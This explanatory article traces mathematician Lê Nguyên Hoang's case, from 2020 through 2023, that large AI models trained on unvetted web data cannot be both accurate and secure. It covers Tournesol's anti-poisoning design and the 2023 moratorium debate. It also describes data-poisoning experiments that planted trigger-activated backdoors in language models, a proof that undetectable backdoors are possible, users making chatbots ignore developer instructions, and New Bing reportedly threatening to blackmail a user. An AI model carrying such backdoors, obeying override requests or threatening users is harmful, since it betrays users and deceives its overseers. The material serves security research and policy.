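# Science4All on ChatGPT and generative AI: Lê Nguyên Hoang's warnings since 2023

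## Science4All and its author before ChatGPT

Science4All is a French-language YouTube channel on which the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang explains mathematics, science and artificial intelligence to a general audience. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hoang argued that companies were releasing such systems to the public before anyone knew how to secure them, and that the developers should be held responsible for the consequences. His warning starts from computer security and software that billions of people already use, while many of the best-known warnings about AI concern future machines that would outthink people.

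### The channel and its author

Hoang launched Science4All in April 2012 as a website where researchers and enthusiasts would share science. He recalls in *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, the site's page about its founder, that many friends promised articles but few delivered. He wrote a great deal himself instead, came to love it, and moved on to video, with a series on general relativity and a documentary about the mathematics that French students learn before the entrance exams for elite engineering schools. Science4All has French and English channels, and the French one became more popular.

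Science4All had over 165,000 subscribers when Hoang spoke in 2020 at AMLD, a machine-learning conference at EPFL in Lausanne, according to the conference. Two undated profiles of him list higher figures, more than 200,000 from the SICT Doctoral School and more than 220,000 from Polytechnique Insights. Both are probably later, since they mention Tournesol, the video-rating platform he co-founded.

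Hoang studied engineering at École Polytechnique in France, took a doctorate in applied mathematics in Montréal and then held a postdoctoral post at MIT. From 2016 he worked at EPFL as a science communicator, and he also became a researcher there in the security of AI algorithms. His group studied how a learning system can keep functioning when some of the people or machines that send it data are faulty or hostile. Early in 2020 he and his colleagues were setting up a cybersecurity company, Calicarpa, to apply their results and software. He became an assistant professor at Télécom Paris in 2026 and continues to work on security there. His book closest to the later warnings is *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), which he wrote with the computer scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi about making AI "robustly beneficial".

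### Language models, recommendations and poisoned data

A large language model is a program trained on a vast collection of text to continue whatever text it receives. When someone asks ChatGPT to draft a letter to a landlord, the model behind it produces the letter piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Language models are a kind of generative AI, a term for systems that produce text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of such material.

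A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts or videos each user of a platform sees. For example, one picks the suggestions beside a YouTube video. It too learns from data, in this case what people post, click on and watch, but it doesn't write anything itself.

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. If a travel app learns from customer reviews which restaurants to suggest, an owner who posts five hundred fake reviews has poisoned it without breaking into the company's computers. Someone could try the same on a language model by filling websites with false claims that its developer will later collect as training text.

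### The case for starting with recommendations

Well before ChatGPT, Hoang held that the AI most in need of attention was the recommendation algorithm. Hoang (2020), in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, argued this from his experience in science communication. YouTube then had about 2 billion users, who watched for half an hour a day on average. Its chief product officer had said in a 2018 interview that 70% of views came from the platform's own recommendations, though outsiders can see little of how the platform works. If that figure is right, recommendations have a large effect on how many people a video reaches. A science video with 100 views would get 70 of them from recommendations, so if YouTube recommended it twice as often, it would get 170 views without being any better. Hoang offered this as a first approximation and left open whether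 knock-on effects would enlarge or shrink the gain.

His example came from the first weeks of COVID-19 in France. On 14 March 2020, Hoang and 38 other French science YouTubers released the same video asking people to keep their distance and, if possible, stay at home. It drew half a million views across at least 28 channels. Hoang estimated that it might have saved around ten lives, and that 10 million views might have saved hundreds. He acknowledged that the estimate is fragile. It assumes that the video persuaded half of its imprudent viewers to be prudent, that prudence cut the number of people each infected person infects from 2 to 0.8, and that exponential growth then ran for eight weeks. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result a great deal. But his argument needs only the weaker premise that good videos already existed and too few people saw them. He concluded that, for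 widely covered topics, the bottleneck in science communication had shifted from producing good material to promoting it.

Hoang doubted that platforms could fix this by deleting bad videos. Deletion invites accusations of censorship, and it does nothing for important news that nobody notices. He preferred to demote doubtful material and promote the best. Facebook had already tried demotion. According to one of its product managers, users used to post material just short of the removal threshold because it spread so well, so the company began recommending such material less. Deciding what counts as the best is harder. Hoang wanted a video to be reliable, but also to deal with something important, teach it well and hold the viewer's attention. He expected science communicators to disagree about all this, and thought any agreement would probably require some form of voting.

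In *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health*, Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi (2020) applied the argument to medicine. They noted that people who discuss AI and health tend to talk about future uses such as drug discovery, while the AI that already chooses what billions of people read and watch arguably matters far more. They cited an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which researchers removed some of the negative posts from people's feeds. Within a week, those people were posting slightly more positive material. They also cited a trial of messages about obesity, in which 65% of the subjects who read about its social risks chose a healthy snack, against 55% of those who read about its health risks. If different messages work on different people, software designed to match material to people could be a powerful public health tool. They therefore asked health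 institutions to declare these algorithms a major risk and a massive opportunity, hoping this would bring political pressure and research money.

This evidence supports influence better than it supports harm. A slight change in the tone of people's posts over one week does not show that anyone's health changed. Hoang and colleagues also acknowledged that misinformation can spread without a recommendation algorithm. *Hold Up*, a French conspiracy documentary about COVID-19, went viral on the video site Vimeo and through shared extracts, and researchers had found large amounts of junk news in public WhatsApp groups.

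Hoang was most explicit about his priorities on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, posted there on 10 February, Hoang (2020) argued that the greatest priority of the day was aligning existing AI, meaning getting it to pursue what people truly want from it. He reasoned that public health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes all depend on good information reaching people, and that algorithms now control its flow. He wrote that he cared about present systems because he worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. Work on present systems, he argued, would draw in the researchers, engineers and politicians needed for the larger problem. Several readers rejected the ranking because the post never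 compared the cause with others on a common scale. Another asked whose values an "aligned" recommender would serve, since the average meat-eater probably does not want videos about animal suffering.

Later in 2020, in a discussion of the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, Hoang applied the standard argument for worrying about AGI to recommenders. Posting as len.hoang.lnh, he began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's goal can't be inferred from its capability. A machine with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, can therefore still be dangerous. Recommenders also have a simple goal, and Hoang thought they were probably the most sophisticated maximisers in existence, with far more money and computing power behind them than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. He added a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about people who conclude too early that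 they understand AI. YouTube was taking in 500 hours of new video a minute, so nobody could view more than a tiny fraction of what shaped its algorithm. Hoang also borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. An algorithm that keeps billions of people busy with political scandals during a deadly pandemic would be a risk factor in this sense.

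The appeal to orthogonality is the weak step here. The thesis allows a system with a narrow goal to be very capable, but it does not show that any particular system is, and money spent is a rough proxy for capability. One reader objected that an AGI could by definition do everything a recommender does and more, so an argument that works for one need not work for the other. Hoang reworded the comment in response but kept the point that the simplicity of a task is a poor guide to the capability of the algorithm that performs it.

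Hoang also thought that recommenders might be harder to align than AGI. He wrote this in a comment on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, in which Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon had proposed the problem to the same forum. Whenever a platform changes its algorithm, creators adjust their videos to exploit the change, and the platform has no AGI to help it get the objective right. Computer scientists call an environment Byzantine when some participants may behave in any way at all, including maliciously. Hoang studied such environments at EPFL, which helps to explain why he saw a security problem where others saw a badly chosen target such as watch time. In an October 2021 update, Vendrov and Nixon conceded that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak and speculative.

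By 2021 Hoang was making a similar complaint about Google's largest models. Google had parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper that raised concerns about language models. In *Google's ethics is alarming*, a forum post with a video, Hoang predicted that Google would probably deploy the most sophisticated AI ever built on a worldwide scale before testing its safety or ethics internally, and with no possibility of an outside audit. He blamed a race that rewarded performance over safety. Readers complained that he had left out Google's side, that Gebru had offered to resign and Mitchell had shared company correspondence with outsiders. They had a point about the departures, but Hoang's claim about the race doesn't depend on how either woman left.

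### Tournesol

In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) made the security argument in its most general form, that nobody should trust an algorithm that learns from uncontrolled data. The most influential algorithms learn largely from material that users post on the web, so anyone who can post enough of it can steer them. The rule is strict because it considers what an attacker could do, regardless of how many attackers there are or what an attack would cost them. As a remedy, they proposed building a large, secure collection of human judgements about what algorithms should recommend. The nonprofit, open-source platform Tournesol exists to gather these judgements.

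Tournesol users pick two YouTube videos and move a slider towards the one they think deserves a wider audience. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the software that has processed these comparisons since September 2023. It first gives each user a trust score, based either on vouching by other users or on an email address from an institution where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization but not a free mail service. This trust score largely determines how much influence the user has over a video's score. The software then turns each user's comparisons into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses, so a video that is repeatedly preferred to highly rated ones gets a high score. Since people use the slider differently and rate different videos, the software puts everyone's scores on a common scale before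 combining them. The combined score is close to the 20th percentile of the weighted votes rather than their average, so a video that nearly everyone finds good will beat one that half the users love and the other half hate. Finally, the software rescales the results to between −100 and 100, and Tournesol uses them to recommend videos on its own site and, through a browser extension, to people on YouTube.

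Much of this design is meant to limit poisoning. Suppose twenty fully trusted users have publicly compared a video, and an attacker then adds a thousand fake accounts that nobody has vouched for. The software caps the combined extra weight of such accounts at 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted total. In this case the cap is 4 votes, or 0.004 of a vote per fake account. Each step along a chain of vouches multiplies trust by 0.8, and Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add at most 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 times that user's own trust to the whole network, however many accounts the user vouches for. In their simulations, though, the settings that best resisted attackers gave less accurate scores when most users were honest.

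By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering some 35,000 videos. That is a very small share of the video available, given that 500 hours are uploaded every minute. The founders had also expected from the start that young, male, technically minded people would be overrepresented among users. A bigger obstacle is that Tournesol's judgements have little effect unless the large platforms adopt them, and Hoang recognised in 2020 that doing so might conflict with the platforms' interest in keeping users watching.

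In 2021, Hoang and colleagues also hoped that Tournesol's data would one day help train a language model that consistently writes things worth communicating, though they called the problem of how to do it very open. They admitted that defences against poisoned data "cannot perform miracles". No algorithm can protect a system when most of its data sources are malicious, and even with fewer attackers, impossibility theorems apply when honest users' data differ widely. In 2022, Hoang and several co-authors built on those theorems in a paper on the impossible safety of large AI models.

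## Why Hoang says large models cannot be both accurate and secure

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hoang and six colleagues posted *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022). "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper that organises existing results. They argued that the largest AI models probably can't be both highly accurate and secure, however well their developers build them. In a footnote they added that Google's approval system had long delayed the paper because one of them was also affiliated with the company.

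*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* is the paper's 2023 revision, with a new title and an eighth author. It describes three features that make these models vulnerable. The first version listed four because it counted two kinds of difference between users separately. The central argument did not change.

### What makes large models vulnerable

The problem starts with the training text, because a developer who wants ever more of it has to take it from people whom nobody has vetted. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. The world's 100 million or so books, at 100,000 words each, have about 10^13, but many of them are outdated or wrong. A billion people who each write 300 words a day produce about 10^15 words in a decade, a hundred times as much as all the books and roughly 250,000 times as much as Wikipedia. Social media conversations supplied 50% of the training data for PaLM,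 a Google language model, while webpages supplied 27%, books 13% and Wikipedia 4%. Some of the accounts posting online are fake, and Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

The next feature is memorisation in high dimension. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the dimension is how many there are. The largest models grew from 213 million parameters in 2017 to 1.6 trillion in early 2021. On many tasks, models did best when they were large enough to reproduce their training data exactly, which is bad for privacy if the data include someone's home address. Models this large may also be less secure. In a simple linear model, each data point constrains the parameters in only one direction. If there are more parameters than data points, honest data leave some directions unconstrained, and an attacker can control those with very few poisoned examples.

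This premise fits language models less well than the paper suggests. A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the tokens outnumber the parameters. But one person writes only about a million words in a decade, which is still far fewer than the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

The last feature is heterogeneity, or how much honest users' data differ. Some honest people would complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Federer, others with Djokovic or Nadal, and collecting more data won't remove this disagreement. Each person's writing is also a small sample full of rare phrases, so even two people with identical habits would produce different data.

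El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard heterogeneity among users as the decisive problem. If most users were honest and each could supply unlimited data of the same kind, known methods could get arbitrarily close to a solution that suits the honest users. But when honest users differ widely, a malicious user can pass for an unusual honest one.

### From training to averages

The paper's mathematics concerns averages, and it applies to training because each training step takes an average. For each user, a loss function measures how badly the model predicts that user's text, and training tries to make the sum of these losses small. At each step, the training program works out a gradient for each user's data, a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to improve the predictions. It then averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the model, so anyone who can shift the average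 can steer the model.

An attacker on the web can supply text but can't send gradients directly. Hoang and others had proved that in one setting, which covers linear and logistic regression, poisoned data can achieve roughly what false gradients can.

Averaging is also a learning problem. If each user's loss is the squared distance between the model's parameters and that user's list of numbers, the best parameters are the average of the lists. A method that secured every learning problem would therefore have to secure averaging.

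Language modelling is one particular learning problem, though, and it might be easier to secure than the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede in a footnote that specific models may escape the impossibility results. They argue, but do not prove, that there is no clear reason why transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, would be a drastic exception.

### The price of privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data barely changes what a trained model reveals. For any user and any set X of possible results, it requires that

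P(result in X with the user's data) ≤ e^ε · P(result in X without it) + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise, which costs accuracy. Suppose N users each contribute a list of d numbers, and every list lies within a distance Δ of some centre. Then for any private method of estimating the average, there are data for which

expected squared error ≥ c · dΔ² / (N² · (log 2d)⁴)

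where c depends on how strict the privacy is. A list of d ordinary-sized numbers has a length of about √d, so Δ tends to grow with √d. Leaving the logarithm aside, the bound then becomes d²/N², and a small error requires many more users than parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need more users than there are people.

Weaker guarantees are easier to meet, but they may protect very little. Some methods protect each piece of data separately instead of everything a person has written. If someone mentions a secret in five emails and ε is 3 for each, then by the simplest calculation the probability of a revealing result can change by a factor of e^15, or more than 3 million. A more careful calculation gives a smaller factor, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues still consider the protection poor. Even protecting everything a person has written can't help when the secret is in someone else's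 messages, such as parents' emails about their child's health.

### The price of resisting poison

Suppose a program has to estimate the average of numbers that users send in. It receives 0 from 99% of them and 10 from the other 1%. In world A, everyone is honest, including the unusual 1%, so the true average is 0.1. In world B, the 1% are fake accounts and all the honest users report 0, so the true average is 0. The program receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to give the same answer. If it answers 0.05, it is wrong by 0.05 either way. Any other answer is further off in at least one world.

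The unavoidable error grows with the heterogeneity of honest users' data. If honest users might report numbers as high as 1,000, the 1% can report 1,000 too. The two possible averages are then 10 and 0, so the program will be wrong by at least 5 in one of the two worlds. If honest numbers never exceed 1, the unavoidable error is only 0.005.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the general version. If f of the N users are fake and the honest users' lists lie within Δ of a centre, no method can guarantee that

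squared error ≤ ½ · (f / (N − f))² · Δ²

Their proof also compares two worlds with identical data, and shows that the error is at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of them. With 100 users, one of them fake, and numbers between 0 and 10, Δ is 5 and the error is at least 5/99, or about 0.05 as before. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the data don't contain the information it would need.

They then apply this to a model with 10^12 parameters when one user in a thousand is fake, and get a squared error of about 10^6, or an error of about 1,000. Since Δ is about 10^6 here, fake users who make up 0.1% of the total can move the average by about 0.1% of Δ.

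A push of that size could still matter late in training, when honest gradients largely cancel out. If a billion honest gradients pointed in independent random directions, their average would be only about 32 long, far less than a coordinated push of 1,000. But the theorem is about distances between lists of numbers, so it can't be used to work out whether such a push would make a chatbot give false answers about vaccines. The privacy bound has the same limitation.

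El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that in another respect the theorem is too optimistic. It assumes that whatever honest users write is worth learning, but real people also post hate speech and false rumours.

### Why they distrust the usual fixes

Developers often respond to such problems by testing a model and repairing what goes wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call these repairs "alchemical", meaning that they may work but no theory guarantees it. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. An auditor who searched YouTube only for "climate change" would have found scientific videos and missed the mostly unscientific ones returned for "climate manipulation".

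Hard-coded rules are easy to get around for the same reason. TikTok removed posts with the hashtag #StoptheSteal but missed #StoptheStealing. Fixes may also fail to carry over to new cases. After press coverage in 2018, developers corrected how a system translated gender-neutral Turkish pronouns, but a similar fault turned up with Hungarian in 2021.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more reliable set of examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think it is promising but doubt that a model that behaves well on most requests will also do so on unexpected ones. GPT-3 gave a factual answer when asked about the conspiracy movement QAnon, but after some questions typical of conspiracy forums, it described QAnon as a government insider exposing the "Deep State". In the revision, they also say that pre-prompting, in which the developer places standing instructions before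 the user's text, offers no guarantee. These instructions are more text for the model to continue, and nobody can check how they will combine with every possible request.

The fixes lack proofs, but this doesn't show that they fail often. A fix that cuts harmful answers from one in ten to one in a million is well worth having. It is less reassuring against an attacker, who can keep searching for a request that works. El-Mhamdi and colleagues preferred Tournesol's approach and called for a moratorium in the meantime.

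### Closing the gap between averages and models

Two years later, *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proved a result about trained models themselves, in the very simple cases of linear and logistic regression. These models predict a number or a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose there are H honest examples and P poisoned ones, and training uses either of two standard averages that resist extreme values. If the model has at least 169 · H²/P² parameters, an attacker can almost certainly choose any version of the model and craft poisoned examples that keep training at that version once training reaches it. With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

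In high dimensions, the gradient from a typical honest example is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move, so the model learns very little from each one. An attacker, however, can make all the poisoned examples push in the same direction. In experiments on two standard sets of small images, Hoang found that making a model larger first helped and then did serious harm, even with at most one poisoned example per hundred honest ones.

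Hoang suggested that language and recommendation models should not exceed billions of parameters, at least in very hostile settings. His suggestion goes well beyond the theorem, which assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions and doesn't show that training would reach the attacker's model. Hoang gave only an informal argument for neural networks, which include language models, and expected the danger to begin at larger sizes for them. He called the results "far from conclusive".

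In the poisoning bound, the unavoidable error depends on the share of fake users and on Δ. Vetting that reduced fake users from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand would cut the error about a hundredfold. A developer could also reduce Δ by accepting a narrower range of text, though this would exclude unusual but honest people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that curated data would be safer, but object that there isn't enough of it for the best performance. They infer this from the success of ever larger models and don't measure how much performance would be lost.

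Traceable sources help only to a limited extent, because the bound already assumes that the developer knows which user supplied which data. They do stop an attacker from gaining influence just by posting more. Hoang (2024) conjectured that models could be roughly 1,000 times larger before the attack worked if training combined whole sources instead of individual examples and each honest source supplied 1,000 examples. He could not prove this, and the estimate assumes that honest sources agree.

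### Experiments on poisoned training data

The most direct evidence on large models came in October 2025 from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

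Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even when theclean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

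This supports Hoang's view that a few malicious contributors can affect a very large model, but probably for a different reason from the one in the lower bounds, where an attacker's influence depends on their share of the users. The attack worked just as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. This is probably because honest text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it counteracts the poison. That resembles the unconstrained directions in the paper's argument about dimension more than disagreement between users.

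Anthropic limits its claims about the experiment to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They also placed the poison directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would end up in training data. They simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters of an open training dataset. Only 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of those, so the overall chance of inclusion was 0.13%. Curation therefore removes most of the poison, but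 the filters don't single it out, since ordinary comments passed at a similar rate of 7.2%. Even 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that dataset. Commercial developers may filter differently.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one brand over another. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred that brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the gap fell to 2.6 points, though smaller models kept more of the bias.

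Other results are mixed on whether poison survives later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) that a backdoor from poison in 0.1% of the initial training data survived clean later training in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and was stronger in the larger ones. Perhaps later training corrects a general bias more easily than a behaviour that it never triggers. If so, the usual fixes would work least well against the attacks that ordinary testing is least likely to find.

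As defences, Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the rest of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, also recommends checking where data come from and whether anyone has altered them, but lists preventing poisoning in large training pipelines as an open problem. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first certified guarantees against poisoning for language generation, including for models that follow instructions or use software tools. These guarantees are proofs that a limited amount of poison cannot change the output in specified ways. They are compatible with the lower bounds, which rule out high accuracy when honest users differ widely and many users are fake, but do not rule out protection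 against smaller attacks.

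## The response to ChatGPT in 2023

When Hoang and his colleagues first argued against large models, they were thinking of GPT-3 and similar systems, which few people outside the industry used directly. ChatGPT was free to anyone who registered, and by January 2023 it had more than 100 million users, according to Murray (2023).

### The January interview

On 16 January 2023, *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT* (Licata Caruso and Berrod, 2023), a front-page story in the French daily *Aujourd'hui en France*, quoted Hoang and three other people. Hoang called ChatGPT a very effective tool for producing text, especially for someone who doesn't much care whether the information is reliable. He also warned that as people began using it at work, for instance to write emails, OpenAI could collect data about them.

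Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, also worried about false information. He feared that people would come to believe everything ChatGPT told them, even though it could make outrageous errors without detecting them. More accurate models should reduce this danger, but not necessarily the one Hoang described, because a propagandist can ask even a very accurate model for false text.

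The other two saw more benefits in ChatGPT. Stéphane Roder, who runs a consultancy that advises large French companies on AI, compared it to the arrival of the car or the computer, though he expected companies to need at least two years to adopt it. Félix Aimé, a researcher at the security company Sekoia.io, said it would help criminals write malicious code and faultless phishing emails. But he thought it helped defenders as much as attackers, since it saved them hours of analysing code, and he had used it extensively himself to hunt for bugs.

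Hoang's remark about emails connects with his paper's concern about models that memorise private information, though neither of his remarks mentions poisoned data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of smart keyboards, which learn from what people type on their phones to suggest the next word. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt a message only after the user has typed it, so encryption does not hide it from the keyboard. In 2018, Google researchers reported training keyboard models on a global commercial scale. Phones sent back changes to the model instead of the text itself, but a model trained this way can still memorise what people wrote.

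Transcripts and reliable accounts of Science4All's 2023 videos on ChatGPT are hard to find, so the best sources for Hoang's position that year are written ones, mainly the revised paper.

### Criticism of the companies' release practices

The revision names ChatGPT, Microsoft's New Bing and Google Bard among the systems that companies were deploying at scale without adequate internal or external audits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that much of the testing relied on human reviewers and often took place after release. New Bing reportedly told one user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Users also found they could make chatbots ignore the developers' instructions with very simple requests.

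The complaint predates ChatGPT. GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling, reportedly produced billions of words a day. When researchers gave it the opening "Two Muslims walk into", it continued with a massacre in a church. El-Mhamdi and colleagues thought anti-Muslim propaganda online was probably part of the cause. If so, propagandists had influenced a commercial product, perhaps without meaning to, and someone who tried to do so deliberately might have more effect.

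They also object to secrecy. Companies often hide the details of their models and how they use them, even from most of their own employees, which rules out internal as well as external audits. Testing the finished product can't fully make up for this. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. If a platform used such a model to moderate posts, someone who knew the backdoor could get a forbidden post past the filter by changing it slightly. The proof doesn't show that any company has done this, but it does mean that an auditor who sees only a model's answers has to trust the developer to some extent.

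El-Mhamdi and colleagues blame a performance race that involves armies and universities as well as companies. They think investors, journalists and politicians encourage it. They cite, for example, a Politico article about a Chinese model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The article's subtitle described European worries about being left out of the global race. They read this as an implicit call to build ever larger models.

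Against this talk of a race, they point out that the Chinese government seems to put control of these technologies ahead of rapid deployment. This is a poor example of caution about safety, because the aim seems to be to protect the government from criticism rather than to protect users. They also note that Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice had to be taken offline in China after it reportedly said that it dreamed of travelling to the United States and was not a huge fan of the government.

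### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In mid-March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told ABC News that he was somewhat frightened that his company's models could be used for large-scale disinformation or cyberattacks, and that society needed time to adapt. *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023), an article by the French advocacy group Alliance VITA, reports both remarks.

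OpenAI argued that releasing its models in stages would give people and governments time to adjust, since a series of moderate changes is easier to adapt to than the sudden arrival of something far more powerful. It also argued that it could not predict in the laboratory all the ways people would use or abuse a model, so it had to learn from real use.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues agree that developers can't predict what users will do, noting that 15% of the searches Google receives each day have never been made before. But they conclude that companies should not release models whose behaviour they can't guarantee. They call the hope of repairing a model with user feedback after release "a very dangerous illusion", partly because fake users can send feedback too.

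Gradual release is a reasonable way to learn about failures whose harm the developer can undo. If a chatbot is rude to a journalist, for example, the developer can correct it within days and little harm is done. But gradual release is a bad way to learn about failures that cause lasting harm, such as a chatbot revealing someone's home address, because a later correction doesn't make the address private again.

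Deployment also has to be gradual. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years before ChatGPT, so the public did not encounter the technology all at once. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after launch, which left little time to learn from a small group of users before exposing a large one.

### What the moratorium would stop

The 2022 version of the paper called for a moratorium on the large-scale development, deployment and commercialisation of these models, by governments as well as companies. It covered any very large model that learns mostly from varied material produced by users, which would include the big platforms' recommendation algorithms. Hoang had long considered those algorithms the more urgent problem.

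In the 2023 revision, El-Mhamdi and colleagues direct the moratorium at rushed deployment and commercialisation, and ask regulators to adopt a "presumption of non-compliance". Regulators would assume that a large model breaks the law, for example on data protection or discrimination, until its developer showed otherwise. The developer would need a certificate from a powerful, well-funded and independent agency before selling the model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this with how aircraft, medicines, food and cars are regulated. They argue that the burden of proof should fall on developers because secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to prove a violation.

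The secrecy argument is good, because companies now benefit from revealing less. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with the paper's mathematical results. The agency might demand proof that fake users could not noticeably affect a model. If the impossibility results apply to language models, no highly accurate model trained on open web text could pass, and the moratorium on such models would be permanent. If the agency accepted good test results instead, it would be relying on the kind of evidence that El-Mhamdi and colleagues call alchemical. It could accept something in between, such as proven protection against a limited number of poisoned documents, but then the important decision would be where to set the limit.

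A long halt would also have drawbacks. Aimé was already using ChatGPT to find bugs, and criminals would be less likely than security companies to respect a ban.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted researchers to use the time on three problems:

- **Privacy across several people's data.** This would mean a stronger form of differential privacy that also covers secrets in other people's messages.
- **Certifying who supplies data.** Ideally, each human being would have one verifiable digital identity, so that nobody could pose as thousands of people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this more urgent because generative AI makes fake accounts easier to run, and they doubt that malicious users will necessarily remain a minority.
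- **Public collections of human judgements.** These would record how people want influential AI systems to behave, and would be secure against manipulation. Tournesol is one attempt, so Hoang had a stake in this recommendation.

The 2022 version also asked for much more spending on testing and auditing before deployment, as with new medicines. It urged scientists to give security more weight when they review papers, hire and promote colleagues, and award grants. These changes would be useful even to someone who rejected the moratorium.

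### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made a much better-known call for a halt. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023). The letter had 20,000 signatures by 11 April, though Alliance VITA noted that nobody had checked the signatories' jobs.

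It is unclear whether Hoang signed the letter or commented on it at the time. He discussed whether to pause AI in an undated episode of the French podcast *Le Futurologue*. My Podcast Data also lists the presumption of non-compliance and what he would do in Altman's place among the episode's topics.

The letter was aimed at the next generation of models and would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 on sale, whereas the moratorium was aimed at products that people were already using. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, while the presumption of non-compliance would keep a model off the market until its developer proved that it complied.

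They were also based on different fears. The letter described AI systems as becoming "human-competitive" and warned of "powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues did not need to assume that machines would rival people, since a model can leak an address or repeat propaganda without being very intelligent. The two did overlap, as the letter also warned about machines flooding information channels with propaganda and called for more robust systems and public funding for safety research.

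Alliance VITA came close to Hoang's position in its criticism of the letter. It complained that the letter ignored the use of personal data and the influence of recommendation algorithms. But it also dismissed the passages about superhuman machines as science fiction, while Hoang worried about both today's systems and much more capable ones. The dismissal was too quick, because concern about today's systems is no reason to think that much more capable ones won't arrive.

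Alliance VITA also thought a pause in training impossible to enforce, since developers of all sizes were working around the world without common rules. Hoang's moratorium was broader, but its ban on sales might have been easier to enforce. A regulator can see which chatbots companies offer in its country but may not know what they are training. At the end of March 2023, Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data protection, showing that a single country could act against a product already in use, though it could not stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT elsewhere.

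### The 2023 complaints in 2026

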